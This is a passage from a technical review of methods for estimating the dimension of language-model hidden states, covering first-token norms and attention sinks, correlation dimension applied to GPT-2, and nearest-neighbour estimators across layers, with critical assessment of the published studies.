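The exponential of the entropy $H$ is a dimension count, like the effective rank but with squared singular values. In Pythia-410M, the entropy fell in the middle layers and rose again towards the end. It stayed high in BERT and varied less across layers in Mamba than in Pythia. It also dipped in the middle layers of an image transformer trained to predict the next patch, but not in four image transformers with other training objectives. Skean and colleagues concluded that next-item prediction makes models discard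 information in the middle layers.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. The square of the largest singular value, $\sigma_1^2$, is the largest sum of squared dot products that any vector of length one can have with the rows of the matrix. One candidate is the direction of the first token, $x_0$. Its sum is $\|x_0\|^2$ from the first token itself plus a contribution from every other token, so

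$$\sigma_1^2 \;\ge\; \|x_0\|^2 + \sum_{i\neq 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between token $i$ and the first token. If the first token holds most of the total squared length, a single singular value has to dominate, whatever the other tokens look like.

For example, suppose the first token has length 1,000 and 100 other tokens each have length 1. The first token contributes 1,000,000 to the total squared length and the others contribute 100 together, so the first token accounts for 99.99 per cent. Even if the other 100 tokens are at right angles to one another, the entropy is only about 0.0015, which corresponds to 1.0015 dimensions. Without the first token, the same formula gives 100 dimensions.

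A first token can dominate the total even if it is far less than a thousand times as long as the others. In this example, a first token of length 10 holds half the total, and one of length 100 holds 99 per cent. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the first token would need a length of 100 to hold half. By this measure, short texts look more compressed than long ones even if the model treats their tokens identically.

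The explanation also fits Skean and colleagues' finding that entropy dropped sharply only where a block's output had been added to the residual stream, and much less inside the blocks. Inside a block, normalisation has already made the first token's vector about as long as the others.

### Measurements and removal

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models, including Pythia-410M, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B. The first token's length typically rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers, and the entropy fell at the same point. Layer-to-layer changes in length and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. In Gemma 7B, the first token is long from the start, and the same imbalance develops because the other tokens shrink.

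The inequality makes a strong correlation almost unavoidable, because the first token is part of the matrix whose entropy is measured. The link between the first token's length and attention sinks is weaker and doesn't follow from arithmetic. The sink rate is the share of heads in a layer that give the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention on average. Changes in the token's length correlated at 0.58 with changes in the sink rate one layer later, but the correlation varied widely between models.

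In Pythia, the very large first token, the low entropy and the sinks all appeared by about training step 1,000 and persisted to the final step, 143,000. The only earlier checkpoints were from step 1, so the order in which the three developed is unknown.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested causation by deleting the first-layer MLP's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The token's length then stayed within a factor of two of the others, and the sinks disappeared at every depth. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, they had to remove the contributions of several layers for the full effect, and in some models sinks remained even though the entropy recovered.

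How much the entropy recovered depends on its unit. The text gives the values in bits, but the same measure is labelled normalised entropy in captions, which usually means a fraction of the maximum. If the unit is bits, an entropy of 0.5 corresponds to only 1.4 dimensions, so it would have hardly recovered. If the values are fractions of the maximum, then for a text of 150 tokens, 0.5 corresponds to about 12 dimensions and 0.02 to 1.1. Either way, the hidden states still use far fewer than 150 dimensions without the very large first token, so that token can't be the only source of concentration in this uncentred measure.

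### Models trained without sinks or massive activations

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one part of the design at a time. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
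| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gated attention | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

Models trained without massive activations from the start can therefore still form sinks. This is compatible with the removal experiment on Llama 3 8B, because that model's weights had already come to depend on the first token's large hidden state.

Gated attention multiplies each coordinate of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's hidden state. The gate can then turn the head off without a sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a gate on the head's output removes sinks, while a gate on the value vectors removes massive activations but leaves the sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that gating the output cut the first token's share of attention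 from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models use this design.

The best evidence on whether gating spreads out the hidden states comes from Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*. They trained matched pairs of Pythia models with and without gates. With gates, the average effective rank of the attention outputs rose from 89 to 153 in the 410-million-parameter model and from 111 to 185 in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. They computed effective rank from the variances of these outputs on 512-token texts, after standardising each coordinate. They therefore measured what attention adds to the residual stream, not the hidden states themselves.

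The largest coordinate in the smaller model's residual stream fell from 320 to 67 on average. This removes much of what forces a single direction to dominate, but it doesn't prove that the hidden states spread out. The inequality gives only a lower bound on the concentration, so the ordinary tokens could still lie close to a few directions.

### Dropping the first token or only centring

Centring does not solve the measurement problem. In the example with 100 ordinary tokens, the mean of all 101 vectors is about a hundredth of the first token's vector, so its length is nearly 10. Subtracting this mean barely changes the first token, but it moves every ordinary token by ten times its own length in the same direction. Ordinary tokens that were at right angles to one another then point in almost the same direction.

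| Measure | All tokens, not centred | All tokens, centred | First token dropped, then centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest component | 99.99% | 99.99% | 1% |
| Participation ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 | 99 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 2.1 | 2.1 | 99 |
| Average cosine between ordinary tokens | 0 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

Researchers therefore need to drop the extreme tokens before they compute the mean. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) corrects an earlier version that had included the markers at the start or end of each protein sequence. Without these markers, the effective dimension was higher but still rose and fell across the layers, so this pattern is not necessarily an artefact of extreme tokens. This matters for the later measurements of intrinsic dimension by layer.

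The extreme tokens also interfere with methods for reading hidden states. Kim and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the next token from the hidden states of a 1-billion-parameter Qwen model. In layers 8 to 28 of the version without gates, the probes did worse than assigning every token the same probability. With standardised coordinates and longer training, they did about as well as probes on the gated model. The hidden states therefore contained the information, but a few huge coordinates had made the probes hard to train.

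Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares autoencoders trained from different random seeds on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. Their top 50 features overlapped by 4 per cent on the original activations and by 86 per cent after the first principal component was removed.

### Whether the other tokens are compressed too

How much of the concentration comes from the first token differs between models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports the first component's share of the variance with and without the first position. Removing that position lowered the share from 96.7 to 3.9 per cent in GPT-2, so almost all the apparent concentration there came from one token per text. The share fell only from 92.4 to 88.2 per cent in Pythia-160M, and from 95.7 to 91.6 per cent in Pythia-1.4B.

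The change in Pythia is larger than these percentages suggest. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component had 22 times as much variance as all the others together with the first tokens included, and 11 times as much without them. If the variance in the other directions stayed about the same, the first tokens supplied roughly half of the first component's variance. They therefore account for only part of the skew that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found in this model.

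Other extreme tokens could supply much of the rest. One per cent of the remaining tokens would be enough if they lay about 33 times as far from the others as a typical token lies from the mean. Kim and colleagues found several sinks per text after the first position in Pythia-410M and the Qwen model, and over 40 per cent of these were at delimiters such as full stops, commas and newlines. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports further sinks in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B but none in Llama 3.1 8B. A better test would exclude every token with an extremely long hidden state vector, at any position.

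*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) provides indirect evidence that Llama's ordinary tokens are spread across many directions. In Llama 3 8B, it took hundreds of principal components to capture 50 to 90 per cent of the variance at every depth, and the largest activation was only 30 to 40. Those figures can't include the very large first token that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured in the same model. The study is about how models represent words, so it probably left out Llama's start marker. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has no such marker, had activations of around 8,000, and one or two components were enough to capture the same share of variance in its middle layers.

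Ordinary tokens do come to point in similar directions. Hoang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.7 between tokens in Pythia-2.8B. A few long vectors cannot explain this, because cosine similarity ignores length and one token in 2,000 affects only 0.1 per cent of pairs. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that, after the layer where the sink forms, the other tokens gradually turn towards the sink token's direction. Ordinary tokens can share this direction and still vary along hundreds of others.

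This weakens the idea that compression makes middle layers good at representing meaning. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that classification and similar tasks worked best with hidden states from layers 25 to 75 per cent of the way through the model, and attributed this to the compressed space. But Skean and colleagues found that middle layers also beat the final layer in Mamba, where entropy does not drop far in the middle layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that texts with different meanings separate cleanly only in later layers, after entropy has begun to rise again.

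## GPT-2 by correlation dimension: counting close pairs, layer by layer

Correlation dimension avoids two problems of the measures used so far. It depends only on the distances between hidden states, so a vector they all share cancels out and centring makes no difference. Extreme tokens also matter less, because one such token among 1,000 takes part in only 0.2 per cent of the pairs. Published values for GPT-2 are below 3, far lower than most other dimension estimates for language models, but they depend heavily on the range of distances used to estimate them.

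### From distances to a slope

The physicists Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia published the method in 1983 to study chaotic systems, whose states often trace out a set with a fractional dimension. It starts from the distance between every pair of points, which makes 499,500 distances for 1,000 points and about 12.5 million for 5,000. For a chosen distance $r$, the researcher then computes the share of pairs that are closer than $r$:

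$$C(r) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\|x_i - x_j\| < r\,\right]$$

The researcher repeats this for many values of $r$, plots $\log C(r)$ against $\log r$, looks for a stretch where the plot is straight, and fits a line to it. The slope of the line is the correlation dimension.

Suppose that doubling $r$ from 0.5 to 1 raises $C$ from 0.01 to 0.04. The slope is

$$\frac{\log 0.04 - \log 0.01}{\log 1 - \log 0.5} = \frac{\log 4}{\log 2} = 2$$

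Points on a flat sheet give this result no matter how many coordinates the surrounding space has, because doubling a disc's radius quadruples its area. For points along a thread, the share would only double, to 0.02, and the slope would be 1.

In theory, the dimension is the slope as $r$ shrinks to zero. No real sample reaches that limit, and *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) points out that any finite set of points formally has dimension zero. Researchers therefore fit the line over intermediate distances. *Non-Normal Route to Chaos* (2026), for example, leaves out the smallest distances, which have too few pairs, and the largest, where $C$ saturates because it already includes nearly every pair.

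A good fit is weak evidence that the slope is accurate, because the plotted points aren't independent. Each pair counted at one distance is counted again at every larger one. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) warns that the error of the fit is not a confidence interval for the dimension.

### What one long axis does

The choice of distances matters most when a cloud is much longer in one direction than in the others. For example, if points are spread evenly through a box that is 100 units long and 1 unit wide in each of ten other directions, $C(r)$ grows as $r^{11}$ at distances well below 1, so the slope is 11. At distances well above 1, a point's neighbours are those within about $r$ of it along the length of the box, wherever they lie in the ten short directions. Doubling $r$ from 5 to 10 raises $C$ from about 0.09 to about 0.19, so the slope is about 1.

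A small sample would hardly reveal the other ten directions. With 1,000 points, fewer than five of the 499,500 pairs would be closer than 0.5 on average. A researcher who fitted the line at distances with many pairs would conclude that the box is roughly one-dimensional.

The effect is weaker but still large in the earlier example of a cloud with variance 100 along one direction and 1 along each of the other 99. If the points are normally distributed, the slope at the median distance is just under 3. It is much steeper at shorter distances, but few pairs are that close.

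### The highest dimension a sample can show

Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, derived a ceiling on the result from the number of points. Suppose the plot is straight all the way up to the diameter of the cloud. At a fraction $\rho$ of the diameter, a set of dimension $D$ then has $C = \rho^D$. There are about $N^2/2$ pairs, so about $N^2\rho^D/2$ of them are that close. For this number not to vanish, the dimension must satisfy, roughly,

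$$D \le \frac{2\log N}{\log (1/\rho)}$$

If the straight stretch must cover at least a factor of ten in distance, then $\rho = 0.1$ and the ceiling is $2\log_{10} N$, which is 6 for 1,000 points, 7.4 for 5,000, 8 for 10,000 and 8.6 for 20,000. A set of dimension 20, which is about what nearest-neighbour methods find in some open language models, would need ten billion points. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* quotes a stricter rule, which requires at least $10^D$ points, so 5,000 points would suffice only up to dimension 3.7.

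An estimate below the ceiling can still be badly wrong. Researchers once wrongly claimed a dimension of about 3 for the entire climate system, as Datseris, Kottlarz and colleagues (2021) note in *Estimating fractal dimensions*. In their comparison of methods, counting close pairs worked best on clean synthetic data, but noise in real measurements affected it more than it affected the other methods.

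### Three sizes of GPT-2

Lee (2024), in *Fractal Analysis of GPT-2 Token Embedding Spaces*, applied the method to the versions of GPT-2 with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters. For the smallest model, ten random subsets of 1,000 token embeddings gave values between 1.410 and 1.433, with an average of 1.418. Subsets of 5,000 tokens gave higher values, which also varied with the number of coordinates:

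| Model | 64 coordinates | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.66 | 2.58 | 2.37 | 2.04 |
| Medium | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| Large | 2.40 | 2.60 | 2.67 | 2.62 |

In all three models, the dimension was highest at the embedding layer, dropped in the first layers and then rose gradually towards the end. Lee suggests that early layers filter out noise and redundancy and later layers build more complex features.

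Lee's main claim is that the correlation dimension is a stable property of the embedding space, and that this stability is evidence that the space is fractal. The ten subsets do agree closely. (The reported standard error of 0.0066 is actually the standard deviation of the ten values; the standard error is about 0.002.) But random samples from any cloud, even one of ordinary random noise, would also agree, because they all estimate the same $C(r)$.

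The paper's stability theorem adds nothing to this. It assumes that the estimate converges to a true dimension as the sample grows, so two large samples probably give similar results. The last step of the proof then changes "probably" to "always" without justification.

A slope that stays constant over a wide range of distances would be evidence of a fractal, but Lee's own figures suggest that the slope varies. Between 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, the estimate still grew by 8.9 per cent for the small model, 8.6 for the medium and 8.0 for the large. Lee takes the slowing growth as a sign of convergence, but the expected value of $C(r)$ at a fixed distance doesn't depend on the number of tokens, so a larger sample should make the slope more precise without making it steeper. The estimate most likely grows because larger samples contain closer pairs, which extend the fit to shorter distances, where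 the plot is steeper. If so, 1.42 and 2.04 are slopes of one curved plot at different distances, and neither is the dimension of the embedding space.

Lee doesn't state the range of distances used in the fit, but the paper's bootstrap test helps narrow it down. The test draws 1,000 tokens from a subset with replacement, so about 500 pairs consist of a token and its own copy, at distance zero. These pairs add about 0.001 to $C(r)$ at every distance, which flattens the plot wherever $C(r)$ is small. Yet the bootstrap average was 1.411, almost the same as before. Unless Lee's code discarded the copies, the fit must have relied on distances at which $C(r)$ was at least about 0.01, or 5,000 pairs. At such distances, the fit can miss many short axes if there are a few long ones.

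### Where the 64 coordinates come from

The three GPT-2 models have widths of 768, 1,024 and 1,280, so none of them has embeddings of 64 to 512 coordinates. Lee doesn't explain how these smaller variants were produced, but discusses them as if the models had been built with different widths, and conjectures how the dimension changes with width in small and large models. Lee also suggests that the large model behaves differently partly because it had more training data, although OpenAI trained all sizes of GPT-2 on the same collection of web pages.

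Lee probably kept only some of the coordinates or projected the embeddings onto fewer directions. If each variant is a projection of the next larger one, the true dimension cannot fall as coordinates are added, because removing coordinates never moves two points further apart and so cannot raise the dimension. In the small model, however, the estimate falls from 2.66 with 64 coordinates to 2.04 with 512. If the variants are related this way, the differences in the table would come from the method and would not show how well GPT-2 uses its width.

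Outlier coordinates like those found in GPT-2's upper layers could explain the pattern, but this is an inference that Lee did not test. A larger selection of coordinates is more likely to include one with very high variance, which would stretch the cloud along one axis and flatten the slope. The coordinate would need high variance, because a large but constant value has no effect on distances. The large model doesn't fit this explanation well, since its estimate rises when the selection grows from 64 to 256 coordinates.

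The layer profile is also hard to interpret because hidden states in later layers depend on the input text, which Lee doesn't describe. If each token went through the model alone, every token was a first token, and the long, nearly identical vectors that first tokens acquire in many models could produce a sudden drop in correlation dimension after the embedding layer. If the tokens came from running text, the comparison between layers would also depend on how often words are repeated, because copies of a common word start close together and move apart as the layers add context.

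The later rise in Lee's profile is compatible with the high average cosine that Ethayarajh found in GPT-2's last layer, because a growing shared vector can raise the cosine without changing the distances between hidden states.

### Dimension inferred from average similarity

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Dimensional Chasm*, found the opposite profile in Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and distilled DeepSeek models: an expansion to roughly 100 dimensions in the early layers, followed by a contraction to roughly 10. They didn't count close pairs. For a text of $n$ tokens with hidden states $t_1, \dots, t_n$, they compute what they call the correlator:

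$$E = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j} t_i\cdot t_j}{n\sum_k \|t_k\|^2}$$

This is essentially the average dot product between different tokens, divided by the average squared length. It behaves much like average cosine similarity.

To get from $E$ to a dimension, Song and colleagues treat a layer as a projection that removes $k$ of the $d$ directions available to a token. They assume that the removed directions are random relative to the token, so each holds about $1/(d-1)$ of its squared length. They also assume that the directions removed from one token are on average at right angles to all the other tokens, so the average dot product doesn't change. The numerator of $E$ then stays the same while the denominator shrinks:

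$$E_{\text{new}} = E\cdot\frac{d-1}{d-1-k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E\,(d-1) = \text{constant}$$

They find the constant by giving the same architecture random weights. In such a network, $E$ falls from layer to layer until it plateaus, and they assume that the tokens fill the whole space there. The constant is the plateau value of $E$ times $(\text{width} - 1)$. With a width of 2,048 and a plateau at 0.005, for instance, it would be about 10.2. A layer with $E = 0.1$ would then have about 103 dimensions, and one with $E = 1$ about 11.

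Song and colleagues acknowledge that the theory depends on simplifying assumptions. The least plausible is that each token loses its own set of directions. If a layer removed the same random directions from all tokens, the dot products would shrink in proportion to the squared lengths, and $E$ would stay the same on average, however many it removed.

A more basic objection is that $E$ contains no information about how the tokens' variation is spread across directions. Apart from a small term, it is the same ratio that approximated the average cosine of a cloud with a shared mean:

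$$E = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+\sum_i\lambda_i} - \frac{1}{n}$$

Here $\mu$ and the $\lambda_i$ describe the tokens of a single text, and $E$ depends on the $\lambda_i$ only through their sum, the total variance. For a given mean and total variance, $E$ is the same whether the tokens vary along one direction or a thousand. Song and colleagues therefore measure how strongly the tokens of a text share a common vector. Correlation dimension ignores this, so the apparent conflict with Lee would disappear even if both had studied the same models.

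The figure of about 10 also depends heavily on the calibration. In the final layers, $E$ is close to 1, so the formula gives little more than the constant plus one, and the constant comes from an untrained network. The reported increase of the final dimension with model size may be due to larger models being wider, so it is weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that language models compress tokens into a space like the one in which humans represent meaning.

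The large first token could exaggerate the expansion. Suppose a text has 100 identical tokens of length 1 and a first token of length 1,000 at right angles to them. The first token dominates the denominator, so $E$ is about 0.0001 and the formula gives an enormous dimension, even though all the other tokens are identical. Song and colleagues don't mention excluding the first token. They report that average cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on length, follows the same broad trend, so the first token is unlikely to explain the whole profile. But it could still lower the minimum of $E$, which they use to calculate the figure of roughly 100.

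### Clouds and paths

Lee's tokens form a cloud, in which order doesn't matter. Grassberger and Procaccia designed their method for paths, where each point is the state of a system at one moment. For a language model, the path might be the sequence of hidden states at one layer as the model generates text. A path has a low dimension if it keeps returning to similar states in an orderly way. Each path comes from one text, so, as with rank collapse, every path can have a low dimension even if the cloud of hidden states from many texts spreads widely.

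On a smooth, densely sampled path, the nearest neighbours of a point are the states just before and after it, which pushes the slope towards 1 whatever the shape of the path. Datseris and colleagues correct for this by leaving out pairs that are close in time.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tracked the newest token's hidden state in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model generating the most probable token at each step. In the first layer, the states were spread much like random vectors, apart from repeated tokens. In the last layer, the states appeared to have a dimension far below the width of 1,536. The value depended on the distance measure, so Jaca et al. treat it only as a sign of structure. They take the result as one of several indications that the model behaves chaotically.

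The low dimension in the last layer may simply come from repetitive text, since a path that revisits the same phrases would have a low dimension without being chaotic. Sampling tokens at random disrupted this result, and always choosing the most probable token is known to encourage repetition. Jaca and colleagues also saw stripes and grids in their plots of recurring states when the model produced lists or reused a template.

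They also measured the dimension of the model's static vocabulary embeddings, about 150,000 in all, and found it much lower than for random vectors of the same width. This is a useful check that Lee's study lacks, but it doesn't establish that the embeddings form a fractal either. Random points with the same unequal variances as the embeddings would be a fairer comparison.

### Paths of predictions

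Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, use the model's predictions instead of its hidden states. At each position in a text, they take the logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token in the vocabulary, which produces a vector with up to about 150,000 entries. If the vectors at two positions are close, the model predicts similar continuations, and one could skip the passage between them without much effect on what follows.

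Each entry in these vectors is the dot product of the final hidden state with a token's output vector, minus a number that is the same for all tokens. A smooth, reversible change of coordinates like this would preserve the dimension in the limit of tiny distances, but it stretches some directions more than others, so measured slopes can differ. The distance also weights rare tokens as much as common ones. The output vectors of rare tokens tend to share a direction, so a small movement of the hidden state along it changes thousands of entries at once.

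On the 60 longest articles of the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, the average dimension settled near 6.5 for well-trained models, including Mamba. With Qwen2.5-7B, individual articles ranged from 3.1 to 9.3. Texts made of explicit repetitions averaged 1.83, and randomly shuffled texts were typically above 10.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii state their fitting rule, which makes their results easier to judge than Lee's. For 20,000 tokens, they fit the line from the distance within which 10 pairs fall to the distance within which about 10,000 fall, out of 200 million pairs. This keeps the fit to short distances, but the range is narrow. With a slope of 6.5, the distance grows only 2.9-fold as the number of pairs grows a thousandfold, and with a slope of 10 it only doubles. This range is enough to compare texts by a consistent rule, but it is weak evidence that language has the same structure at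 all scales.

They also tested how much the estimate depends on the number of coordinates. To save computation, they added the entries together in groups. For one article, 151,643 entries gave a dimension of 5.92 and 10,000 groups gave 5.81, but 300 groups gave 6.77. Merging coordinates this way cannot raise the true dimension, so the increase is an error in the estimate. Fewer coordinates also made the estimate too high in Lee's small model.

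It is less clear what high and low values mean. Shuffling raises the dimension, yet answers that GPT-4o made incoherent on purpose averaged 3.96, compared with 5.04 for normal answers. On an article with a long list of obscure scholars, the five models that invented names had dimensions below 5, while the two that recalled the real names had 6.7 and 8.5. Du and Tanaka-Ishii suggest that the measure can indicate hallucination, but the evidence is limited to seven models and one article.

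### When generated text starts to loop

The link with repetition has better support. If a text repeats a 30-token phrase exactly and the model's predictions repeat with it, one pair in 30 is at distance zero. $C(r)$ then hardly changes at short distances, so its slope there is close to zero. In practice the predictions shift slightly with each repetition, so the slope is low but positive.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, tracked the dimension as models generated text. They gave Qwen3-4B-Base the first 1,000 tokens of an article on Heidegger and recalculated the slope after every new token. In one run, the dimension fell sharply as the text became repetitive, but the share of distinct word pairs dropped only once the repetition was explicit. Across many runs, making the sampling less random produced exact loops more often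 and lowered the average dimension. The dimension also fell in some conditions with few exact loops, where the text reused a template or kept returning to the same idea.

These values can't be compared with those from 2025. The earlier paper fitted distances of roughly 100 to 500, but Du and Tanaka-Ishii found that range too sensitive for tracking a text as it grows, and used 500 to 1,200 instead. The two ranges would have given the same dimension if the plot had been straight across both. Du and Tanaka-Ishii count a text as collapsed if its dimension falls to 8 or below, but ordinary articles averaged about 6.5 in the earlier paper.

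They then tried to prevent the collapse by changing the model's internal state. Before a collapse, the stored value vectors of earlier tokens increasingly varied along one slowly changing direction. Weakening the most persistent directions raised the share of texts that stayed above the threshold from 8 to 56 per cent at a moderately low level of randomness. Weakening the same number of random directions helped less.

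This is causal evidence that a few directions inside the model help keep a text in a loop. The size of the benefit is less certain because the measure of success is the correlation dimension itself. Du and Tanaka-Ishii also had other language models rate the texts and found no loss of quality, but they included only texts that stayed above the threshold.

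## Open language models by nearest neighbours: a dimension that rises and falls with depth

Counting close pairs requires an impractically large sample when the dimension is high. Most researchers who estimate the dimension of hidden states in open language models therefore use only each point's nearest neighbours. Their estimates are mostly in the tens, for models with widths of 768 to 4,096. The estimates usually rise in the early layers, peak around the middle and fall towards the end. Lee's correlation dimension for GPT-2 instead fell in the first layers and then rose.

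### How two distances give a dimension

The TwoNN estimator, which Elena Facco and colleagues published in 2017, needs two numbers for each point: the distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and the distance $r_2$ to its second nearest. Suppose the points are spread evenly in the small region around one of them. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points inside a ball of radius $r$ is proportional to $r^d$. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$, so the chance that it lies within $r_2/\mu$ of the centre is $(1/\mu)^d$. In other words,

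$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \mu\right) = \mu^{-d}$$

On a flat sheet, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of all points. In 20 dimensions this happens about once in a million points, and for half of them the second neighbour is less than 3.6 per cent farther away than the first. The logarithm of the ratio averages $1/d$, which gives the estimate

$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\frac{r_{2}(x_i)}{r_{1}(x_i)}\right]^{-1}$$

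An average logarithm of 0.05 therefore means 20 dimensions. Multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the ratios unchanged, and so does adding the same vector to every hidden state.

Two neighbours per point make the estimate sensitive to small disturbances. An older maximum-likelihood estimator uses $k$ neighbours. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, give its formula for a single point:

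$$\hat d(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{r_k(x)}{r_i(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

With $k = 2$ only the TwoNN ratio is left. Gride, a newer generalisation of TwoNN, skips the closest neighbours and compares, for example, the 64th with the 32nd. A ball has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/d}$ to hold twice as many points, so the dimension is roughly $\ln 2$ divided by the logarithm of that ratio. (The actual estimate uses the exact distribution of the ratio.)

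The size of the neighbourhood matters because noise dominates at very short distances, while curvature and changes in density distort the estimate at long ones. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) plotted the Gride estimate against $k$, the rank of the nearer neighbour, and chose a $k$ where the curve was nearly flat, usually around 32. Halving or doubling $k$ hardly changed their results.

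### The profile across layers

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed account of how this dimension changes with depth in large transformers, in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*. In models trained on protein sequences and images, they found that the dimension rises in the first layers, falls sharply in the intermediate ones, and then stays about the same or forms a second, shallow peak. Their analysis of text covered only one language model.

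Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, reports a similar rise and fall in six models from three families.

| Model | Width | Peak, TwoNN | Share of width | Peak, maximum likelihood | Last layer, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 2.5% | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 2.5% | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 2.8% | 27.0 | 17.4 |
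| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 1.3% | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 1.0% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 1.1% | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The TwoNN peaks are very close together, but they come from only about 1,800 hidden states per layer, taken from every position in the sampled passages. Small samples make differences in dimension look smaller, and many nearest neighbours may be occurrences of the same common word.

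Cheng and colleagues used larger samples and one token per text. They cut novels, Wikipedia articles and a general training corpus into extracts of 20 words and punctuation marks, and recorded the last token's hidden state for 10,000 extracts at a time. Their five models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and OPT-6.7B, all have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. In four of them, the main peak in dimension began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five had a second peak near the end, but only OLMo's was as high as its first.

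When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of each corpus before cutting it up, the dimension stayed low in every layer. Untrained models had no peak, and in Pythia the peak grew during training. Shuffling preserves word frequencies, and an untrained model has the same architecture as a trained one, so neither word frequencies nor architecture can produce the peak alone. The peak requires both a trained model and text in a meaningful order.

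### Probes before and after the peak

Cheng and colleagues also trained small nonlinear probes on each layer. As the dimension rose, the probes became worse at predicting a sentence's length and which of 1,000 words it contained. They became better at detecting two swapped words, two clauses in the wrong order, or a noun or verb replaced at random. Accuracy on these three tasks generally reached its maximum in the layers around the dimension's peak and stayed close to that maximum in later layers. The accuracy of linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments followed the same pattern.

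OPT is the most informative case, because its probes improved late and its peak is also late. In the other models, anything that changes between layers 7 and 20 would coincide with the peak. Models with an earlier peak also predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's onset and the prediction error. That correlation uses 15 combinations of model and corpus but only five models, so the reported p-value of 0.01 overstates the evidence.

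Cheng and colleagues tested whether different layers or models arrange texts in the same way. They found each text's nearest neighbour in one layer, then checked how that neighbour ranked by closeness to the text in another layer or model. Texts that were neighbours in the peak layers were often far apart in the input layer, but they tended to be close in the peak layers of other models, so the models had learned similar arrangements.

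Valeriani and colleagues placed the best semantic content later, at the low point after the first peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the methods explain the difference, because the earlier study averaged over all tokens and used a nearest-neighbour classifier. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because Cheng and colleagues' probes still worked well after the peak and so would work at the low point too. A nearest-neighbour classifier also needs texts of the same kind to lie close together, which may take the model a few more layers.

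Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, estimated the dimension of representations in 28 open models answering multiple-choice questions. The estimates were mostly between 5 and 37. The dimension rose and fell clearly with depth in the outputs of the MLP blocks, but changed more smoothly in the residual stream. To find the depth at which a model reaches its answer, they applied the final normalisation and output matrix to the hidden states of intermediate layers. In most models, the correct answer began to emerge at or just after the peak in dimension.

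The pattern did not hold for arithmetic problems, where accuracy in the larger Pythia models started to rise after a low point in the dimension. Joshi and colleagues describe the link as a correlation. They found that the dimension of the last layer no longer correlated with accuracy once they excluded models that did no better than the baseline.

### A dominant direction in the same layers

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) found what looks like the opposite result in *The Shape of Learning*. They centred the hidden states of Wikipedia text and computed the first principal component's share of the variance. This share was highest in the middle layers of decoders, which predict the next token, and roughly level across the layers of encoders such as BERT.

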